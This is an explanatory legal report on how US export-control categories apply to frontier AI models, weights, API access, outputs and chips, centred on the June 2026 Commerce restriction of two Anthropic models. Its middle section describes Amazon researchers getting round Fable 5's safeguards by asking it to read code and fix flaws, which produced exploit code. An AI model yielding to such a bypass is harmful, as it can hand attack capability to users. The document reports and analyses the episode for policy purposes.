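# How Legal Classification as a Weapon, a Dual-Use Item or a Commercial Product Decides What Governments Can Do About Frontier AI

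## What legal categories can a technology fall into?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies sell them as software services for writing, programming and research, but the same models can help a user find exploitable flaws in computer systems or work through the engineering of a weapon. Governments that want to act on them have mostly had to use statutes written before the models existed. Those statutes classify technologies as weapons of mass destruction (WMD, meaning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and usually the missiles that deliver them), military goods, dual-use items with both civil and military uses, or ordinary commercial products.

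A technology's legal category affects how quickly a government can act. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its dual-use export powers to stop foreign nationals from using two models made by the AI company Anthropic. It did this by private letter, without public rule-making. Acting under ordinary product law would have taken longer.

### The four categories

American law assigns different categories of technology to different agencies. The most restrictive categories cover technology connected with weapons of mass destruction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls exports of the steel vessels that hold reactor cores, even if they are used only to generate electricity. A company that wants to share know-how for producing special nuclear material, the fissile material used in bombs and reactor fuel, must go through the Department of Energy. Both agencies act under the Atomic Energy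 Act of 1954, according to *Part 734*, the chapter on agency jurisdiction in the dual-use rules run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). No licence is available for chemical weapons, because the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, prohibits their development, production, stockpiling and use.

Some technologies, such as fighter jets, are classified as military items. The State Department regulates their export under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Items on the department's United States Munitions List are called munitions or defence articles. According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), the act also governs AI built directly into a weapons system, such as the software that steers a missile.

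Dual-use items can be ordinary industrial parts. BIS's *Part 772*, a chapter of definitions, gives the example of a valve at least 5 millimetres across, with a bellows seal, made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain of their alloys. A valve that meets all three conditions is on the Commerce Control List, the list of dual-use items that may need an export licence. The governing statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which BIS applies through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

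Cremean's example of a commercial product is fertiliser containing ammonium nitrate. Bomb-makers have used it, but farmers need it and factories abroad make it, so strict export control would add little security. The commercial category covers whatever the other categories leave out. A commercial product of US origin is still subject to the EAR. An unlisted item is labelled EAR99 and can normally be exported without a licence, though BIS can require one in particular cases.

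The boundaries between these categories are blurry. Officials decide which category an object belongs in, and they can move it to another. Cremean notes that chips from washing machines and breast pumps can be reused in weapons, and that the satellite positioning system GPS began as a military project. BIS's own list includes a "600 series" of entries for munitions, many of which the State Department used to control.

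### What follows from a category

A technology's legal category determines which agency oversees it, which statute applies and what the state can demand. The state bans nerve agents and requires a licence for the jet or the valve. It can also impose secrecy. Published patents are normally free of export control, but not if the government has put the invention under a secrecy order. For commercial products, the usual demands are testing, disclosure, compensation for damage, fines and recall of defective products.

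Those commercial powers can be strict. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) compares the tools that three jurisdictions use on commercial AI. China requires a security assessment and a filing before any public-facing generative model launches, and more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. A government with such laws has less reason to classify a model as a weapon in order to control it.

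The category also determines how much warning and court review a company gets. A US agency that wants a new rule for ordinary products must normally publish a proposal, take comments and be prepared to defend the rule in court. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts dual-use controls from the general statutory rules on public comment and judicial review, except for penalties and enforcement of a separate anti-boycott law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore act quickly, and it can single out one company by sending an is-informed letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for stated transactions.

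A plaintiff can still argue in court that officials went beyond what the statute allows, and a customer who lost access to one of the Anthropic models made that argument within two weeks. Cremean, writing before the case, expected judges to defer to the government on exports.

### Two ways into control

An item comes under export control because an official list describes it, or because of who will use it and for what.

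The Commerce Control List has ten categories, running from nuclear materials to propulsion systems. Each has five groups: equipment, testing and production gear, materials, software and technology. Many entries give measurable thresholds, so an exporter can check a product against the text. A company that is unsure can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for a classification.

A catch-all control applies to an item because of its intended use, without describing the item. *EAR Part 744*, a Commerce Department slide deck by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, lists the main US ones, which cover nuclear, missile and drone, chemical and biological, military, and military-intelligence uses. An ordinary dairy pump needs a licence if the seller knows that the buyer wants it for a nerve-agent plant. BIS defines "knowledge" to include having reason to know, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by ignoring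 warning signs. ECRA also covers conduct, and under it BIS restricts what US persons may do to support such programmes abroad.

US export controls cover information shared inside the country, because controls limited to border crossings would be easy to evade. Under the deemed export rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the US counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in California who shows controlled drawings to a colleague on a work visa may need the same licence as if she had posted them overseas. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or US permanent residents.

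The EAR do not cover published information, except for some encryption software and files that let a machine tool produce a gun. Posting something on a public website counts as publishing it. This exclusion matters a great deal for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

### Why a general-purpose model fits badly

Most software and information on control lists is there because of its link to another listed item, usually a piece of equipment. The EAR defines "technology" as the information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item, in any form from a blueprint to a conversation. It defines "software" as one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium, where a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute.

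Only "required" technology counts, meaning only the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for bringing a product up to the controlled level. In an example from BIS, a product needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production methods A, B and C together get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E takes the product past 400. Only D and E are then required technology, although nobody could make the product without A, B and C.

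The test for "specially designed" has two steps. The first covers an item if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for a listed performance or function, or if it is a part or piece of software for use with a listed item. The second excludes the item if any of six exclusions applies. BIS illustrates the first step with a garage door opener. Like a controlled detonator system, the opener sends a coded signal that makes another device act, but its short range and simple coding are not what make a detonator system work. One of the exclusions applies to general-purpose software developed with no knowledge that it would go into a particular product or type of product. The developer has to prove this with documents from the time of development, such as design notes or marketing plans.

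In a 2026 analysis, Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and arms control, applied these tests to AI. He used the versions in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international regime whose lists many states copy. Basic machine-learning algorithms mostly fail the "required" test, because they have so many uses that they are not peculiarly responsible for any one of them. Training data is harder to classify. Raw data enables little, but the more purposefully people select, label and structure it, the more the data set reveals what the finished model is for. A trained model can be judged in the same way, by how far its makers shaped it towards a controlled function. Arms makers often commission their own proprietary data, which makes their models fairly easy to classify.

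The method does not work for general-purpose models. Brockmann concedes that developers design some models for many applications and sell them off the shelf, and that these models may still end up in sensitive military systems. He thinks controlling every transfer of them would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. He adds that states already differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed", so two states could classify the same model differently.

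The 400 MHz example helps show why the "peculiarly responsible" test is hard to apply to an AI model. Suppose a list entry covers radar above a certain performance level, and an engineer reaches that level with a chatbot's help. The answer that solved the problem was perhaps peculiarly responsible, but the model as a whole hardly was, since it was trained on an enormous mixture of text and can do many unrelated tasks. The model is much more like methods A, B and C.

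A government could reply that a model would start to look like D and E if it turned out to be what enabled otherwise incapable teams to cross a controlled threshold. That argument needs a named threshold and a named item, however, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the June letter identified no item for which the Anthropic models were necessary. Governments could instead list models by their own technical parameters, which would make the link to another item unnecessary. Brockmann suggests new entries of this kind for specific sensitive systems such as facial recognition. Where governments have done neither, they have to rely mostly on catch-all controls.

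### Weights, access, outputs and hardware

"Controlling AI" can mean controlling any of four different things, and the legal fit varies from one to the next.

Computing hardware fits export-control categories best because chips are physical and countable, and their performance is measurable. BIS can define a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of double-precision computing power within 41,600 cubic feet, and an inspector could check whether a machine meets that definition. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that until June 2026, export controls had applied to AI almost entirely through rules on chips.

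Model weights are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without its developer, remove its safeguards and share copies, and no later order will bring the copies back. Rozenshtein thinks that, of the things a model company handles, weights fit export law most cleanly. A control on weights alone would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive them, but it would affect the company's own foreign employees through the deemed-export rule.

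With API access, people use a model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can refuse requests, record them or close accounts, so a state that controls access can cut off use, which it can't do once others have the weights. Whether API access counts as an "export" is disputed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* leans towards no, because the user sees neither weights nor source code.

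The old definitions apply fairly well to a model's outputs, meaning the answers it gives. A missile schematic is controlled technical data whether an engineer or a model drew it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute put plain questions to models from four leading US developers, without trying to get around safeguards. Every model gave information that would probably count as ITAR-controlled in at least one category of munitions. Nobody built the items to check the answers, so the tests establish more about legal exposure than about danger. Applying the rules to outputs would be difficult in practice, because the provider would have to classify each answer as it appears and know the reader's nationality and location.

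How much each category allows, and what it leaves the company by way of protection, varies by country. The usual pattern, with the safeguards as they stand in US law, is this:

| Category | Typical instruments | Typical safeguards for the company |
|---|---|---|
| WMD-related | Treaty bans; nuclear export licences; secrecy; criminal penalties | Formal licensing procedures for civil nuclear work; none for a banned weapon |
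| Military | Export licences for goods, technical data and services | Right to ask the State Department whether an item is on its list; no court review of the listing itself |
| Dual-use | Licences by item, destination, user or use; is-informed letters; fines; orders denying export privileges | Published list; classification on request; exclusion for published information; little notice and narrow court review |
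| Commercial | Testing and disclosure duties; liability; fines; recall | Public comment on new rules; full court review |

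## How does US export law classify AI models today?

The Commerce Control List has no entry for AI model weights. It had one from January 2025 until 19 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it. Over the same period, BIS kept adding detail to its rules on the chips that train and run models. A US company selling a frontier model abroad now faces few licence requirements for the model but many for the hardware it runs on.

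### Weights

The former entry for model weights, 4E091, came from the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule also introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips. In the entry's number, 4 is the category for computers and E is the group for technology.

The entry covered the weights of any closed-weight model trained on more than 10^26 computational operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A closed-weight model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Training compute is a rough measure of what a model can do, but a developer can count it before the model is finished, and an official can check the figure against chip records.

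BIS exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, since a buyer who couldn't get a licence could download a better model. A licence exception let companies headquartered in the United States and a group of close allies receive controlled weights on certain conditions. Training a model overseas would not necessarily have avoided the control. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that 4E091 came with its own foreign direct product rule, a type of rule that extends US controls to things made abroad with US technology.

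Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced it was rescinding the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised to formalise the rescission in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Some commentary, including the Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic letter, treats the announcement as the rescission itself.

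The formal rescission took another eighteen months. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and collects public comments afterwards. BIS wrote that it "formally rescinds" the regulations and that they had "never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission included 4E091, the entry for model weights. That entry was therefore still in the regulations when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, but the department relied on other provisions.

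Because no entry describes the weights of a general-purpose model, they fall by default into EAR99, the label for unlisted items. Weights that a developer has adapted for a listed function, such as guiding a missile, could still come under the entry for that function. An EAR99 item needs a licence if it is going to an embargoed country such as Cuba or North Korea, to a company on the government's Entity List of restricted parties, or to a weapons or military-intelligence use covered by the catch-all controls. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by letter. Otherwise the exporter needs no licence. On this reading, a US developer could send closed frontier weights to an ordinary civilian company in Shanghai without a licence. Commercial self-interest is now the main barrier to such an export, since the weights are a developer's most valuable asset.

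The removal of 4E091 also reopened the question of whether weights are "technology" or "software". The answer matters for foreign employees because the deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Weights are a little like object code because they are a long string of numbers that no person can read. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. That is the more likely answer, since BIS put weights in the technology group when it last had to decide.

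### Access over the internet

BIS answers companies' questions about the rules in advisory opinions. Three opinions on cloud services are the main authority on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, but BIS wrote all of them years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

In 2008 a company asked whether renting out computing power was an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that it was not, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Providers therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. The Bureau kept one exception, under which US persons need a licence if they know that their service will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, even if the service falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

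According to the trade lawyer Thomas DeButts's (2014) summary of the 2011 opinion, a foreign national employed to maintain a cloud provider's servers does not receive a deemed export of the customers' files stored on them merely by doing that work. If she gets access to other controlled technology, the ordinary deemed export rule applies.

The closest precedent for a hosted AI model is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). The company requesting it wanted to let customers, including foreign governments, use programs on its servers without downloading them. BIS reasoned that a customer sends data to a US server and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country and there is no basis for a licence requirement, but it added that "there may be export of technology in this context". All three opinions were still on the bureau's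 *Advisory Opinions* page in 2026.

As far as the software goes, API access to a model fits the 2014 facts well, because the user sends a prompt and receives text but does not receive the weights. The 2009 opinion fits less well. The company that requested it told BIS that it could not see what its customers were running, whereas an AI provider supplies the model itself and can log every prompt. The provider would therefore find it harder to claim that it did not know about a customer's weapons project. BIS warned in the 2009 letter that different facts might bring different obligations.

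The government's best reply is that access begins to resemble a transfer of the model if it allows distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on enough of the first model's answers to reproduce its abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the comparison weak. Engineers can similarly recover source code from object code, though slowly and imperfectly, and BIS still leaves object code out of the deemed export rule. In a 2016 rule, BIS also declined to treat merely potential access to technology as a release. These points are strongest for foreign nationals inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. But even an API customer abroad receives no code.

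Congress has started to change the statute. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), BIS does not consider cloud computing services to be exports, and the bill would let it license remote access and punish violations. The *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use, through a network connection, of an item located elsewhere. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Secretary would have to inform two congressional committees of planned rules but would not need their approval.

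The bill's supporters talk mostly about rented chips, but its wording is broader. An "item" under the export statute can be hardware, software or technology, so a hosted model would plausibly qualify. That would remove much of the doubt about API access. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins, and the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging passage on 25 June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

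### Answers as controlled technology

The 2014 qualification about technology matters more for AI than it did for online software shops, because a model's answer can be technical information. The answer is controlled if it contains unpublished technology that the list covers and sending it to the recipient would require a licence.

In BIS's example of a product controlled at 400 MHz, only methods D and E, which take it over that threshold, are controlled technology. A chatbot reply that explains methods A, B and C to a foreign user therefore contains nothing that the entry controls. But if the reply explains D, and D is not public, the provider may have exported controlled technology without anyone at the company reading the exchange.

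Much of what a model produces repeats public text and so escapes control. The Just Security essay on outputs gives three reasons why this defence is limited. First, a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that was never published, or go beyond those facts. Second, some training data may never have met the legal test for publication. Third, a reply to one user's prompt is a private message, so it is not published just because anyone can use the chatbot. The first reason seems the most important, and it matters more as models get better at original technical work.

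Liability is less clear. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority to decide whether to send the item out. The Just Security essay argues that this must be the company that built and hosts the model, since the foreign user is the recipient. Civil liability is strict, so the developer can still be liable when a user tricks the model into answering. The 2009 opinion probably does not apply to chatbots. BIS wrote there that a cloud provider is not the exporter when a customer exports data that the customer has stored or generated on the provider's machines, but that customer was running its own programs, whereas a chatbot provider's own model generates the data.

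These rules are hard for companies to apply. Export lawyers can spend hours classifying a single document. Information that may need no licence to share with a Canadian in Canada may be illegal to share with a Russian in Russia, and users can lie about where they are. A provider that blocked every subject on the control lists would cut off much legitimate engineering and research. The essay calls for official guidance that concentrates on the most sensitive fields and considers whether foreign models give the same answers. Considering foreign models could shrink the problem considerably, since a refusal by a US model achieves little if a Chinese one will answer.

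### Chips and overseas data centres

BIS has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but until November 2026 a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. The 2009 opinion treated such rentals as a service, and BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the new rule as narrowing that carve-out without entirely overturning it.

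BIS restricts the rental of computing power through a licence requirement on chips, without declaring that rental is an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre supplying significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The regulations already required a licence to send these companies the chips themselves.

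"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of what a frontier training run uses. Splitting a customer's work between sites doesn't avoid the rule, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. The duty also applies to chips already installed. An operator that starts serving such a customer later needs a licence at that point, whether or not it took part in the original purchase. Operators already serving one have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case and requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers. It exempted the recommendation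 systems that online shops and social networks use.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be passed on. US-headquartered companies are exempt there if they meet reporting requirements. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements "contestable", so parts of this may be disputed.

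The US government controls computing power more firmly than models partly because chip controls limit the models a rival can build for itself, whereas a rival denied an American model can still train its own. BIS says it is concerned that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

Commercial policy points the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) repeats that the United States wants the world to adopt its technology for legitimate commercial purposes. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) American developers earn money from foreign customers, and the administration said in 2025 that the Diffusion Rule had stifled innovation. The politics of chips are simpler. In the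 Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar said the best American AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January. The conditions in the Federal Register text include a cap on shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States, and a requirement that the buyer screen for unauthorised remote users. Chip controls are firmer than model controls in that they are detailed and BIS enforces them, but how strict they are at a given moment depends on trade policy.

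### Published weights

The exclusion for published information covers weights if the public can obtain them and pass them on without restriction. Weights on a public download page normally meet that test. Some developers release weights under licences that limit redistribution, and a government lawyer might argue that those weights are not fully published, even though anyone can obtain a copy.

Published weights have no export classification because they are not subject to the EAR. They are not EAR99, since that label applies only to items subject to the regulations, and the catch-all controls on items do not cover them either. The restriction on US persons remains, and BIS noted in its 2009 opinion that it can apply even where the item involved is outside the EAR. An American consultant who knowingly helped a foreign chemical weapons programme to use an open-weight model would still need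 a licence, which BIS would not grant.

Joe Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once weights are public and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint under current law is the weights while they are still private, when a single company holds them and a single letter can stop a transfer. Another is the chips that a foreign developer needs to train a model or a large user needs to run one. Chip controls are slow and blunt, and they do little about a small group running a downloaded model on modest hardware.

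A more sceptical essay in Just Security opposes blanket software bans. It argues that controls on open-source models would be porous and would harm American influence, and that governments should instead judge each model's risks and decide how its developer may release it. Both positions require a decision before publication, and neither helps with models that foreign companies publish. Lawfare reports that, for Chinese open-weight models, the Trump administration has been weighing an Entity List designation for the developer Moonshot AI, sanctions, and liability for US companies that host the models.

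### One model by four routes

Suppose that a company in Seattle has trained a closed general-purpose model using 3 × 10^26 operations. One of its customers is a logistics firm in Bengaluru with no military business, and one of its engineers in Seattle is an Indian citizen on a work visa.

The company wants to send its customer in India a copy of the model's weights. If BIS had enforced 4E091, the company would have needed a licence, because the model is over the threshold and India was not among the allies covered by the exception. The weights are now EAR99 by default, so the company can send them. If officials objected, they could send an is-informed letter, and the company would struggle to argue that moving the files to India was not an export.

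A customer who uses the model through an API sends prompts to a server in Virginia. Under the 2014 opinion, no software leaves the country, so the service needs no licence, though an individual answer could still contain controlled technology. A letter stopping the service would rest on the disputed claim that access is an export. If the company runs the model in a Mumbai data centre to speed up replies, copying the weights there is an export, even though they go only to the company's own machines.

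**Foreign employee.** If the engineer can open the weight files, her company has probably made a deemed export to India. A deemed export of an EAR99 item needs no licence, but a new control on weights, whether imposed by letter or by a change to the control list, could suddenly bar her from her own work. If she only types questions into an internal version of the model, her position is much like that of the customer in Bengaluru. The answers she gets carry more risk than the customer's, because unreleased models may lack the usual safeguards. The Just Security essay on outputs recommends the technology control plans that universities and defence contractors already use, with staff screening and logs of what people ask.

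**Publication.** The company posts the weights on its website for anyone to download. It needs no licence to do so unless BIS has intervened beforehand. Once the weights are posted, the EAR no longer cover them. Both the firm in Bengaluru and a buyer in Pyongyang can then download them, although the company could not lawfully have sold the Pyongyang buyer a copy the day before. The result would have been the same under 4E091, because BIS had exempted open-weight models from that entry.

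## How did the US government halt two commercial models in June 2026?

Under the rules as BIS had applied them, a company could let foreign customers use a closed model over the internet without a licence. That changed for two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote privately to the company. By the end of the evening, Anthropic had switched both models off for every customer, including Americans.

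### Release, letter and shutdown

Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April with a limited group of companies and institutions. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic thought the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release more widely. On Tuesday 9 June the company launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners doing defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and pass blocked questions to an older model. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

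Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called someone in the administration on the Thursday. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

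Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, quotes its main sentence. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He mentioned a risk that the models would reach military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

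The licence requirement formally applied only to foreigners, but it led to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that greeted Fable 5 every minute that evening, and the model kept replying until almost 9:59 p.m., so Anthropic either had more time than that or did not keep strictly to the deadline. The shutdown also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

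Anthropic's engineers were at the Commerce Department by Monday 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to the company's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 again to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove counts more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on that list. An American company therefore needed an exemption from an export control because some of its staff were foreign. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

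Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now" presented. His letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for releasing models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the last commitment covers future models as well as Mythos and Fable. Lutnick could reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

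Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the company's promises in more detail. The licence requirement covered two models, but it led the company to promise designated agencies early access to future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. The company also promised quick notice of serious jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), computing power for government testing, and work on a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

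### How serious was the weakness?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the problem grave. In his account, summarised by Rozenshtein, a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic declined to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and officials turned to export controls as a last resort. Press reports that Mayer Brown relies on went further, describing access to the model's unrestricted skills, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working attack code.

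Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same evening. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that the demonstration had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. By 30 June Anthropic had studied the full Amazon report and added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how a flaw could be exploited. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but conceded that it would also interrupt harmless programming work more often.

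The comparison with weaker models is the best evidence on either side, and other people could repeat it. But it measures only what one technique yielded in one report, and on 12 June officials could not have known how much more the same gap might yield. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep Mythos's abilities from the public, and a small gap in them could reasonably alarm someone who had just heard of it. Anthropic had said at launch that small gaps were inevitable. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

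The government has not published its own assessment. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, examined both the old and new safeguards and thought they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the case for an emergency was weak. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, told Schneider that he couldn't tell whether the flaw needed a fix within half a day.

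### The laws Lutnick cited

Lawyers had to guess at the legal basis until Bloomberg obtained the letter, which showed that Lutnick had relied on two provisions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* had pointed to a different one, the catch-all control on weapons of mass destruction. That was a sensible guess because BIS had regularly used that power to send is-informed letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, often before publishing a broader rule.

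The first was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Congress wrote section 4817 for "emerging and foundational technologies" that existing lists miss. Under the U.S. Code the process has two stages:

1. **Identification.** The President leads a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify technologies. Each must be essential to national security and must not already fall within certain lists, such as the munitions list. The agencies have to consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, what controls would do to its development at home, and whether controls would really limit its spread. There must be a period for public notice and comment.
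2. **Control.** The Commerce Secretary then sets controls on the technology "identified" in this way. He may start with interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

So the statute expressly allows a letter like Lutnick's, but at the second stage, after identification. The government's best argument is that an interim control is meant for urgent cases and would be useless if officials had to finish a public consultation first. But the text better supports the opposing reading, that "interim" describes the control and does not remove the identification step before it. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the interagency and public process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this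 power before.

The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may inform a company, without a prior identification process, that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the regulations because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with embargoed countries such as Cuba and Iran.

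The rule covers military-intelligence "end uses" and "end users." An end use means developing, operating or repairing items on the military lists in support of a military-intelligence body. Looking for flaws in a bank's software would not obviously qualify. An end user is the body itself, such as Russia's GRU, and what it does with the item hardly matters. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick did not explain which end uses the models enabled. He could probably have met that objection by relying on the end users instead.

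Neither provision is sufficient on its own. Section 4817 has no list of countries and could support a worldwide control, but it first requires a process that Commerce seems to have skipped. Section 744.22 requires no such process but is tied to a handful of countries. Both apply only if there is an export, re-export or transfer.

### Is a model "technology"?

This question arises mainly under section 4817, which covers only "technology". Section 744.22 covers any item, including software.

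The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. It helps the government that the weights are plainly information and that BIS classed them as technology in the Diffusion Rule. Rozenshtein treats them as the actual technology in the case. A government lawyer could add that the weights are necessary to produce the finished AI service, which would be the "something else" the definition requires.

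Mayer Brown objects that Lutnick controlled the model itself, which BIS had never done, and named no item for which the model was necessary. The word "models" appears in the regulations' definition of technology, but it has been there since at least 1996 and was not written with AI in mind. On balance, the government has the stronger argument on weights. Its argument is much weaker for a hosted service, which nearly all of Anthropic's customers were using.

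Section 4817(b)(4) also bars the Secretary from using this power on technology described in section 1702(b), which protects "informational materials" from controls under the emergency-powers statute behind most US sanctions. The Harvard essay overlooks this provision and describes the protection as a limit that the EAR lack. A customer who sued over the letter argued that Fable 5 was informational material. If a court agreed, the first ground would probably fall and the second could survive.

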